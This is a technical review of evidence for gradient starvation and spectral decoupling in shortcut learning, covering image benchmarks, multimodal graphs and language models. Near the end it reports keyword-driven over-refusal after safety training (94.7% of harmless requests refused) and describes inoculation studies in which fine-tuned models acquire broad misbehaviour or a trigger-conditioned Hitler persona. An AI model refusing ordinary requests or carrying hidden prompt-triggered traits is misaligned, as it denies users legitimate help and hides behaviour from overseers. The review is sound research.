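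Results for other methods depend heavily on the data used for tuning. DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks that includes Colored MNIST, trains networks in some environments and tests them in another. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports that, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, standard training and three alternatives all scored between 10.0% and 10.6% when the colours were reversed. *Fishr* (2021) reports that standard training scored 28.7% and IRM 58.5% when settings were chosen using the test environment.

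A network that follows colour scores well on validation images from the training environments, so careful tuning on those images selects a network that relies on colour. This would also apply to spectral decoupling.

### Hair colour in CelebA

On the CelebA hair-colour task, Pezeshki and colleagues used spectral decoupling to raise worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which needs each person's gender label during training, reached 87.8% on the worst group.

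Spectral decoupling did not use gender labels for training, but it did use them for tuning. The search chose values for four settings, two for each class, that gave the best worst-group accuracy, and computing that accuracy requires knowing which examples are blond men. So the method still needs someone to identify the shortcut and label some examples, unless another way of choosing the values works.

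The comparison also depends on how well standard training is tuned. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method they tested. Standard training then reached 72.8% on the worst group and spectral decoupling reached 81.4%, a gain of about 9 points instead of 43.

### Less reliance on gender, or more faces labelled blond?

A classifier can do better on blond men by labeling more faces "blond", without learning anything new about hair. This would raise accuracy on both blond groups and lower it on both non-blond groups.

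Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods with standard training on CelebA, using the same architecture and tuning procedure for all. Spectral decoupling had the highest average accuracy across the four groups, at 88.6% compared with 80.3% for standard training. They kept the class-specific targets from the original experiment, but tuning led them to use a penalty strength of 10 for both classes, over a hundred times the original values.

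The results for each group show the pattern expected from a shifted threshold. The last column below is calculated rather than measured, by lowering the standard network's threshold for "blond" until its accuracy on non-blond women matches that of spectral decoupling. The calculation assumes that the logits in each group follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Group | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Standard training, shifted threshold |
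|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 42.8% | 73.3% | 65% |
| Blond women | 83.3% | 96.6% | 94% |
| Non-blond men | 99.3% | 96.4% | 97% |
| Non-blond women | 95.9% | 88.0% | 88% |

By this estimate, the shift alone would account for about 22 of the 31 points gained on blond men. The distance between the average logits of blond women and blond men, measured in widths of the bell curve, is 1.15 under standard training and 1.20 with the penalty. The network separates blond from non-blond faces a little better with the penalty, but gender appears to influence its output about as much as before.

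Group DRO had almost the same average, 88.5%. Its accuracy was 80.0% on blond men, 92.1% on blond women, and about 91% on both non-blond groups. The gap between blond women and blond men was 12 points, compared with 23 for spectral decoupling, so group DRO does seem to have reduced the reliance on gender.

The penalty predictably moves the threshold, since the original settings gave blond examples a larger target margin than the others. The larger margin also helps counteract the class imbalance.

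This explanation is tentative, because each of these CelebA figures comes from a single run and real logits need not follow bell curves. By the same calculation, shifting the threshold could give the standard network a worst-group accuracy of at most about 78%, so the original 83.2% probably includes some improvement beyond a threshold shift. Measuring how much would require tuning a standard network's threshold on the same validation data, and none of these comparisons includes that baseline.

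### Tuning with and without group labels

Puli and colleagues ran the most useful tests of whether spectral decoupling works in practice, on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They chose the settings in two ways. First, they used group labels in the validation data to pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. Second, they used only class labels and picked the settings with the highest accuracy averaged over classes.

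| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, group labels | 72.8% | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| CelebA, class labels only | 57.5% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Waterbirds, group labels | 70.8% | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| Waterbirds, class labels only | 69.1% | 78.7% | 71.7% |
| CivilComments, group labels | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments, class labels only | 60.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |

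Spectral decoupling needs only one network, while Just Train Twice needs two. The second is trained with extra weight on the examples the first gets wrong. This method depends on the first network relying on the shortcut, and group labels help to choose settings that make it do so.

The gains without group labels are the best evidence for the penalty, and they look plausible given the theory. If the core feature determines the label, a network that follows it gets the validation examples right whether or not the shortcut fits them, so it can have higher ordinary validation accuracy than a network that relies on the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, however, a network that follows the shortcut scores higher on the same kind of validation data.

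Each figure comes from only two runs, though, and on CelebA with group labels the standard network's results had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, larger than the gain. The gains on the other two datasets were much larger than the variation between runs. Using group labels for tuning improved standard training on CelebA by 15 points, more than the penalty did in either setting.

Puli and colleagues also used class-specific settings, because the classes in all three datasets are unbalanced. A shifted threshold could therefore explain some of these gains too, and choosing settings by the average accuracy on each class would encourage such a shift. Their other three losses that favour equal margins gave similar improvements, so the explanation isn't specific to spectral decoupling.

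For comparison, refitting the last layer of a standard network on balanced data reached 92.9% on Waterbirds in the experiments described earlier. That method needs group labels for the refitting data, and the networks differed, but the result suggests that the penalty leaves much of the problem unsolved.

### Small adversarial changes

In the third of the original tests, Pezeshki and colleagues used adversarial examples to check whether the penalty also moves the boundary away from the data in a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss.

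With the penalty, accuracy on the attacked images rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, and accuracy on the original images stayed at about 93%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. The strength of the penalty was chosen based on the average of the accuracies on original and attacked images.

The trouble is that an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. It follows the slope of the loss, and a penalty on the logits can make that slope misleading. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed that this had happened with logit squeezing, the earlier penalty from Kannan and colleagues. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with it and attacked them with increasing effort:

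| Attack | Accuracy, handwritten digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 70.6% | 27.0% |
| More and larger steps | 39.0% | 7.0% |
| The same, from many random starting points | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the apparent robustness disappeared. A network trained on attacked images held up much better, and its accuracy on the digits fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit squeezing had created many local peaks where an attack could get stuck.

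Their networks were also trained with random noise added to the images and with much stronger penalties, so this doesn't prove that spectral decoupling gives false robustness. But any single attack gives only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible change, so the true accuracy could be far below 67.7%.

Another reason for doubt is that the standard network in the test by Pezeshki and colleagues still classified 30.1% of the attacked images correctly. In the 2018 tests by Mosbach and colleagues, an undefended network misclassified every attacked CIFAR-10 image, even with the default attack, which allowed changes of about 6% of the pixel range. Pezeshki and colleagues' attack may have been rather weak, unless its limit of 0.05 is based on a different measure of the change. Repeating the attack with more steps and many starting points would take little compute.

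Robustness to these changes, even if real, would mainly support the claim that the penalty moves the decision boundary away from the data. It would be weak evidence about whether the model relies on shortcuts like gender or background.

### Several shortcuts at once

CelebA has one known shortcut, whereas Shrestha and colleagues designed Biased MNIST to have seven. Each image is a grid of nine cells, one of which contains the digit that the network must recognise. Seven other properties, such as the background colour, the texture and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of the training images. In the test images, they match only at the rate expected by chance.

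Each shortcut has many exceptions, but if the shortcuts vary independently, a rough calculation suggests that together they identify the digit in over 95% of the training images. The digit itself is always correct, so this seems like a good setting for a method that makes a network learn more features.

Spectral decoupling did not help, reaching 41.3% compared with 42.0% for standard training, averaged over three runs. Improvement was possible, since Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network performs poorly on, reached 56.6%.

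Shrestha and colleagues also used GQA-OOD, which tests a network on questions about photographs, with both common and rare answers. Spectral decoupling had the highest average accuracy across the two kinds, at 46.9%, compared with 44.8% for standard training. These results again come from a single run.

*OccamNets* (2022) tested the penalty on three more image tasks, with five runs each:

| Task | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
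|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, with stronger shortcuts | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| COCO-on-Places, objects on misleading backgrounds | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| BAR, photographs of actions | 51.3% | 51.3% |

The first two are especially disappointing because the researchers tuned the settings on validation data without the shortcut, so access to suitable tuning data is not enough. The paper proposes a network that can answer at an early layer when an example is easy. That network scored 65.0% on this version of Biased MNIST, and adding spectral decoupling lowered its score to 55.2%.

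*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) may contain the most direct test of starvation. Each training image is a collage of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. Any one of the four is enough to determine the label. Standard networks used only the handwritten digit. When just one of the other pictures was informative at test time, their accuracy was about 50%, which is chance for two classes.

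With spectral decoupling, the networks scored 99.1% using the handwritten digit and again about 50% using any of the other features. The theory implies this result when the digit predicts the label without exception, because the digit alone can then give every training image the ideal margin. But this is a serious limitation for a method meant to stop one perfect feature from crowding out the rest.

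### Medical images

Pohjonen and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on microscope images of prostate tissue, first with an artificial shortcut. In the training set, 25% of the benign images but only 2.5% of the cancerous ones had 16 small squares cut out of them. In the test set, every cancerous image had the cutouts and no benign image did, so a network that had learned to associate the cutouts with benign tissue would miss cancers.

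The networks reached 75.2% accuracy with weight decay and 83.7% with spectral decoupling, and the share of cancerous images they detected rose from 52.3% to 71.5%. Networks that trained with cutouts in every image, and so had no shortcut to learn, reached 87.5% accuracy.

Only the version with four settings produced this 8.5-point gain, after a long search on the test images. A shifted threshold may again explain part of it. If the two classes count equally, accuracy on benign images fell from about 98% to 96%, and the shift would account for roughly 5 of the 8.5 points under the bell-curve calculation used for CelebA.

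The simple penalty did better on a different problem. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on images from a hospital in Helsinki and tested them on four sets of images, each less similar to the training data than the last. The penalty's advantage over weight decay grew from 0.35 points on the most similar set to 9.5 points on images from a hospital in the Netherlands. They chose the penalty's strength using validation images from Helsinki, so this gain did not depend on seeing data from the new hospital.

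Part of the difference between the hospitals was the strength of the stains that make the tissue visible. Correcting for this raised the accuracy of the weight-decay networks by 7.5 points, although the networks trained with spectral decoupling still did better. Spectral decoupling also helped when the researchers blurred the images or weakened one of the two stains, but not when they weakened the other. It therefore seems to make networks less sensitive to some changes in appearance, which is useful but isn't the same as avoiding a shortcut.

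The networks trained with spectral decoupling had no weight decay, and the comparison lacks networks trained with neither penalty. So some of the difference could come from removing weight decay.

In a third experiment, the networks had to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. One training set had positive and negative images from similar sources. The other added many negative images from a single hospital, so the networks could use an image's source as a shortcut. The extra images lowered a standard measure of how well the networks ranked positive images above negative ones, by 0.065 for one method and 0.067 for the other. Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that spectral decoupling didn't prevent shortcut learning here. They also state that it performed better overall, but weight decay has the higher scores in their text, perhaps because they listed the two methods in the wrong order.

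### When does the penalty help?

Recent comparisons tend to leave out spectral decoupling, so they add little evidence about it. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares its method with 15 others, none of which is spectral decoupling. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also omits it, although its experiments would be a demanding test because they remove every example that contradicts the shortcut from the Waterbirds and CelebA training data.

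Tuning also remains a problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) runs its competing methods without searching over their settings, and warns that the results can fall below published ones that relied on group labels. Such a comparison could easily underestimate a method as sensitive as the four-setting version of spectral decoupling, whereas tuning on the test data overestimates performance.

The table lists the change from standard training, or from weight decay in the prostate experiments, in percentage points:

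| Test | Source | Change | Data used to choose the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Pezeshki and colleagues | +44.7 | Test environment |
| Colored MNIST, after standard training | Zhang and colleagues | +38.2 | Test environment |
| CelebA, worst group | Pezeshki and colleagues | +42.9 | Group labels |
| CelebA, worst group | Puli and colleagues | +8.6 | Group labels |
| CelebA, worst group | Puli and colleagues | +12.8 | Class labels |
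| Waterbirds, worst group | Puli and colleagues | +9.6 | Class labels |
| CivilComments, worst group | Puli and colleagues | +7.1 | Class labels |
| CelebA, average over groups | Shrestha and colleagues | +8.3 | Balanced validation data |
| Biased MNIST | Shrestha and colleagues | −0.7 | Balanced validation data |
| COCO-on-Places | *OccamNets* | −0.2 | Validation data without the shortcut |
| Prostate images with cutouts | Pohjonen and colleagues | +8.5 | Test images |
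| Prostate images, new hospital | Pohjonen and colleagues | +9.5 | Validation images from the original hospital |

Spectral decoupling is most promising when the core feature nearly determines the label and the training data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments roughly fit this description, and a realistic gain on them is about 7 to 13 points. COCO-on-Places and Biased MNIST seem to fit it too, but spectral decoupling didn't help on either. The method takes almost no effort to try.

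The gains on CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and the cutouts all came from two-class tasks with separate settings for each class. With the same settings for both classes, the penalty has clearly succeeded against a known shortcut only on artificial tasks (Colored MNIST and the synthetic data that Puli and colleagues designed). This makes it more likely that correcting for unbalanced classes, or shifting the threshold in some other way, is an important part of how the method works on real data.

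There is little reason to expect the penalty to help when the shortcut has no exceptions, and the collage results confirm this. When the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, as in Colored MNIST, the penalty can succeed only if researchers use information from outside the training data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

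## Has starvation been shown in multimodal and language models?

The best evidence comes from a model that combines text with images. The gradient for the images shrank while both inputs shared one loss, and recovered when the images had their own loss. In language models, one well-designed experiment shows a failure that looks like starvation, but it did not measure gradients. Several other papers use the term for effects with different causes.

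A convincing demonstration should measure the gradient that reaches the weaker feature, or how well the network learns it. It should also show that this measure recovers when researchers remove or suppress the dominant feature. Without that recovery, a fading gradient or poor learning of the weaker feature is little evidence of starvation, as in the CivilComments and brightness experiments.

### Text and images in one model

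In *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Each node has a text and an image, and links connect related nodes. In their Grocery dataset, the text is more informative than the images. A simple network classified 86.6% of the nodes correctly from text alone and 73.4% from images alone.

Their Proposition 1 limits the gradient that a single node can send to the image part of the network:

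gradient size ≤ η · |r| · C

Here r is the error that remains after the network has used all its inputs, so it serves as the error signal. If the text makes r small, the images get little gradient, however much they could still contribute. Yan and colleagues treat C as a constant, although it includes the final layer's weights, which change during training.

The factor η describes a different effect, which arises because graph networks repeatedly average each node's signal with those of its neighbours. If a node keeps a share α of its own signal at each of L layers, η is α^L, so with α = 0.5 and three layers the limit falls to an eighth. This would happen even if the network had no text. Yan and colleagues count both effects as gradient starvation, but only the shrinking error involves one feature suppressing another.

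They tracked gradients on Grocery in four networks, which helps separate the two. In the two networks that sent every signal through graph layers, the gradient for the images faded quickly. The third also had a direct path around those layers, so η was 1. Its gradient was large at first and then faded too, as expected from the shared error. The fourth kept the direct path and added a separate loss for each input, based on predictions from that input alone. The gradients for text and images then stayed substantial.

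The separate loss is a reasonable substitute for removing the text. Its error signal depends only on how well the images predict the category, so it provides roughly the same gradient as training on the images alone.

Yan and colleagues also corrupted the stronger input at test time, which forces the network to rely on the weaker one. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 100 is perfect:

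| Dataset | Intact inputs, shared loss | Intact inputs, separate losses added | Stronger input corrupted, shared loss | Stronger input corrupted, separate losses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | 81.2 | 80.8 | 12.4 | 40.3 |
| Toys | 80.9 | 81.5 | 37.7 | 56.0 |
| Reddit-M | 84.4 | 83.5 | 49.9 | 60.1 |
| Movies | 53.0 | 53.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 |

The separate losses helped on every dataset when the text, which was the stronger input, was unreliable, but made almost no difference when the text was intact. If starvation was the cause, it did little harm until the text became unreliable.

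However, the corruption test doesn't show how much the network had learned about the images, because the network averages the predictions of its text, image and graph parts. A bad prediction from the corrupted text can outweigh a good one from the image. Refitting a final layer on the image part alone would show whether that part lacked the information or was only outweighed.

One result fits the theory badly. OGM-GE, an existing method that rescales gradients during training to keep the inputs in balance, lowered the score with corrupted text on Grocery from 12.4 to 10.0. It should have helped at least a little if a dominant input were the whole problem. Yan and colleagues suggest that such rescaling comes too late once the graph layers have mixed the inputs. Starvation is still the most likely explanation for the fading gradient in the network with the direct path, though they tracked gradients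 on only one dataset.

### Coarse and fine patterns in images

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tried removing the dominant feature. They split images into components ranging from coarse (gradual changes in brightness across the picture) to fine (small repeated details). They then trained a series of networks from scratch, each time deleting more of the coarse components from the training and test images.

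Most of the images, such as microscope images of tissue and photographs of fabrics, came from fields where texture matters more than shape. Networks trained on complete images got most of their accuracy from a few coarse components, which mainly reflect things like shading and camera effects. Deleting these components raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%, and the networks then relied more on fine detail. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

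This is surprising because the complete images contain everything that the reduced ones do, yet the networks learned the fine patterns better once the coarse ones were removed. The result held across several architectures and optimisers.

But the recovery is only partial evidence of gradient starvation. Şirin and colleagues cite earlier theory for the role of gradients, and the improvement could have other causes. Coarse components account for most of the variation in an image, so when they are removed, the normalisation inside the network scales up the fine ones, which may be enough to speed up learning. The network also has less irrelevant shading to overfit. A better test would hold the scale of the fine components fixed and compare the gradients that reach them with and without the coarse ones.

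The largest gains, of up to 40%, came from images with artificial fog. These gains are weaker evidence because fog mainly alters the coarse components. In the main experiment, the researchers deleted those components after adding the fog, which also removed much of the fog. With blur, which damages fine detail instead, deleting the coarse components sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### A cheat that removes supervision

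Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, the model predicts each token of a correct answer given all the correct tokens before it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that a model can use these earlier tokens to fit most of an answer without learning to produce it by itself.

Their task uses a star-shaped graph. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model gets a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, and must write out the path. This is easy if it works backwards from the goal. But in training, the model also sees the previous node of the correct path. Only one link leads onwards from that node, so the model can look up the next one. The lookup fails only at the first step, where the model has to choose an arm.

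Transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, failed at this task, and so did Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same kind they did no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, which confirms that they had learned the lookup.

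For the later tokens, this looks very much like starvation. The model can predict each of these tokens either from the previous node or by tracing the route back from the goal. Once it has learned to use the previous node, its error on these tokens is close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient for learning to trace the route.

The first token is different because its gradient is large but very hard to learn from. With five arms, a model that guesses gives the correct node a probability of 20%, so the error signal stays at 0.8 until the model memorises the answers. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the first token as receiving too little gradient, which isn't quite right.

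Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why the first node is hard to learn. Suppose that finding it takes five steps, that the model could learn any of ten procedures for each step, and that one wrong procedure makes the final answer useless. The model would have to search 100,000 combinations with no sign of getting closer. It could have learned one step at a time from the later tokens, but the lookup already predicts those correctly, so they leave no errors to learn from.

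They hid the correct path during training to block the lookup, so the models had to predict every node from the graph alone. In most cases the models could no longer fit even the training data. But on some easier graphs, models learned the whole task, including the first node. One of these models became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if it was working backwards.

This recovery is good evidence that the lookup had prevented the models from learning the route. The natural explanation is that the error on the later tokens faded, although the experiment didn't track gradients. Writing the path in reverse also solved the problem, but it removes the difficult first choice, so we can learn little about starvation from this result.

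More data would not prevent the cheat, because the lookup works on every example. It is unclear how often ordinary text has this structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that stories might have it, because a model could learn to write an ending that follows from the conflict and backstory, and so never learn to plan the backstory in advance.

### Looser uses of the term

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) claim to find gradient starvation in language models. They trained a small transformer on artificial code and measured the gradients for syntax tokens, such as "LET" and the equals sign, and for variable names. The gradient for the variable names was small early in training and rose sharply once the gradient for the syntax had faded.

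Blocking the gradients from syntax tokens or deleting syntax markers from the code made the model learn the links between variables sooner. So the study includes both a gradient measurement and a recovery of the suppressed learning. But the gradient for the variables was small while the loss was still high, whereas in starvation the gradient is small because little error is left.

Their main explanation involves attention, which sets how much each earlier token influences a prediction. Attention weights add up to one, so if a syntax token has nearly all the weight, the right variable has almost none. The gradient for increasing the variable's weight is proportional to the weight it already has. When the syntax token's attention score is higher by 5, the variable's weight is only about 0.007, so even a large error barely changes it. This does hinder learning, but by blocking the error rather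 than using it up.

They also argue that the loss curves more steeply in directions related to syntax, so gradient descent learns those first. Their argument approximates the loss as quadratic, and in a quadratic loss the steep directions don't reduce the gradient in the shallow ones. As with squared error, the network learns the weaker directions late, but not because of the stronger ones. (Steep directions do limit how large a learning rate is safe, which slows everything down.)

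Zhao and Du's experiments on larger models give less direct evidence of starvation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to fill in missing variable names in Python code, adding an objective that rewards attention to the right earlier variable. The model scored 0.362, compared with 0.343 after ordinary fine-tuning. This objective would probably help with the task whether or not starvation was a problem.

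*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely still. This position paper argues that during supervised fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on example answers), common, easy tokens use up an "optimization budget" before the model learns the rare tokens that matter for reasoning. It recommends weighting tokens differently in the loss.

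The problem with this argument is that each token has its own error signal. Once the model learns to predict an easy token, that token's gradient shrinks, and the hard tokens make up more of each update. For example, suppose 5% of tokens are hard and have an error signal of 0.5, while the rest have a signal of 0.01. If the gradients are otherwise similar in size, the hard tokens contribute about 72% of the total. A model may well learn rare tokens slowly because they are rare, and reweighting could help with that, but learning the easy tokens does not remove the hard tokens' error signal.

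### Refusals and saturated rewards

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of gradient starvation to safety training for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to teach the models to refuse harmful requests. The model writes several answers to each request, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and the update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

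Liu and colleagues describe three phases of training. During the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and refusals came to depend on the format of the prompt. Between steps 40 and 100, refusals depended less on format and more on sensitive keywords. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the policy-gradient loss became much smaller. Liu and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts left too little gradient for the model to learn what matters, the intent behind a request.

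The reliance on keywords is well supported. Liu and colleagues rewrote 150 harmful requests as harmless ones that kept the sensitive words. After standard GRPO training, a 7-billion-parameter model refused 98.7% of the harmful requests but also 94.7% of the harmless ones.

The case for starvation is weaker. The paper calls its analysis heuristic, and it uses a linear model in which the shortcut barely varies and the right response is almost always a refusal. A constant prediction would do nearly as well. The analysis therefore mainly shows that a model doesn't need to learn about intent if refusing is nearly always correct.

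This may also have been true of the real training. The only harmless requests that Liu and colleagues describe in the training data are rewritten ones, which belong to their proposed remedy. If the standard run lacked them, the model could have earned the full reward by refusing everything. The rewarded response would then not have depended on intent, so training would not have encouraged the model to learn it, even without shortcuts.

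The loss of gradient also has a simpler explanation. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same request. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the answers earn the same reward, the policy gradient for that request is exactly zero. This is true whichever feature the model used to earn the reward. The gradient vanishes even when every answer fails, whereas in an ordinary classifier the error signal is strongest when the answer is wrong.

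If the model writes four answers per request and each reward is 0 or 1, about one request in eight gives no gradient when the success rate is 50%. At 99%, about 96% of requests give none. A shortcut could cause this by raising the success rate, and the effect on learning would resemble starvation. But genuine progress would also raise the success rate, so the shrinking loss could come from either.

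The proposed remedy adds the harmless requests to the training data and penalises reliance on format. With both changes, the training loss stayed higher, and the average rate of false refusals on three standard tests fell from 74% to 31%. Nearly all of this drop came from the harmless requests, which reduced the rate to 29% without the penalty, while the penalty alone reduced it only to 70%. Starvation theory predicts that the harmless requests will help, because they are exceptions to the keyword shortcut, but training on them would probably reduce false refusals under almost any theory.

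### Starving an unwanted trait on purpose

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses something close to starvation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers that were in Spanish and in capital letters, but wanted them to learn only the capitals. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example. When tested without the instruction, the models almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

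Tan and colleagues explain this by reduced pressure to learn. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training has less reason to change the model's behaviour in general. The capitals are still unexpected, so they still produce a strong error signal. Here the instruction acts as the shortcut, and it starves an unwanted feature.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a formula. Training can be described as giving each answer an implicit reward, which is larger the more training needs to raise that answer's probability. If the instruction alone already raises the log-probability of an answer by A, the reward that remains is

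remaining reward = original reward − βA

where β is a scaling factor. For example, an instruction that makes an answer ten times as likely has A = 2.3.

Instructions that elicit the trait more strongly should therefore work better, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found this in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues also tracked both traits during training. With the Spanish instruction, capitalised English answers became very likely, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon levelled off. These probabilities reflect what the model learned but don't measure the gradient itself.

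Reduced pressure is probably not the whole explanation. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that fixed, arbitrary training prompts can also stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. The model still learns the trait, but learns to show it only when the prompt is present. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation works better when training uses fewer different prompts. This fits the same account, because a trait is easier to tie to a few prompts than to many.

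The content of the prompt matters in some cases. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which tends to make models misbehave outside coding too. Prompts that described the flawed code or a malicious assistant reduced this wider misbehaviour. An irrelevant prompt did not, and neither did a similarly worded prompt that left out the flaw.

Still, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a model can learn a lot despite inoculation. In one experiment, the inoculated models never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt, which mentioned only "a well-known 20th-century person". That prompt is unlikely to have made Hitler such a common answer before training, so the gradient was probably still large enough for the models to learn the trait.
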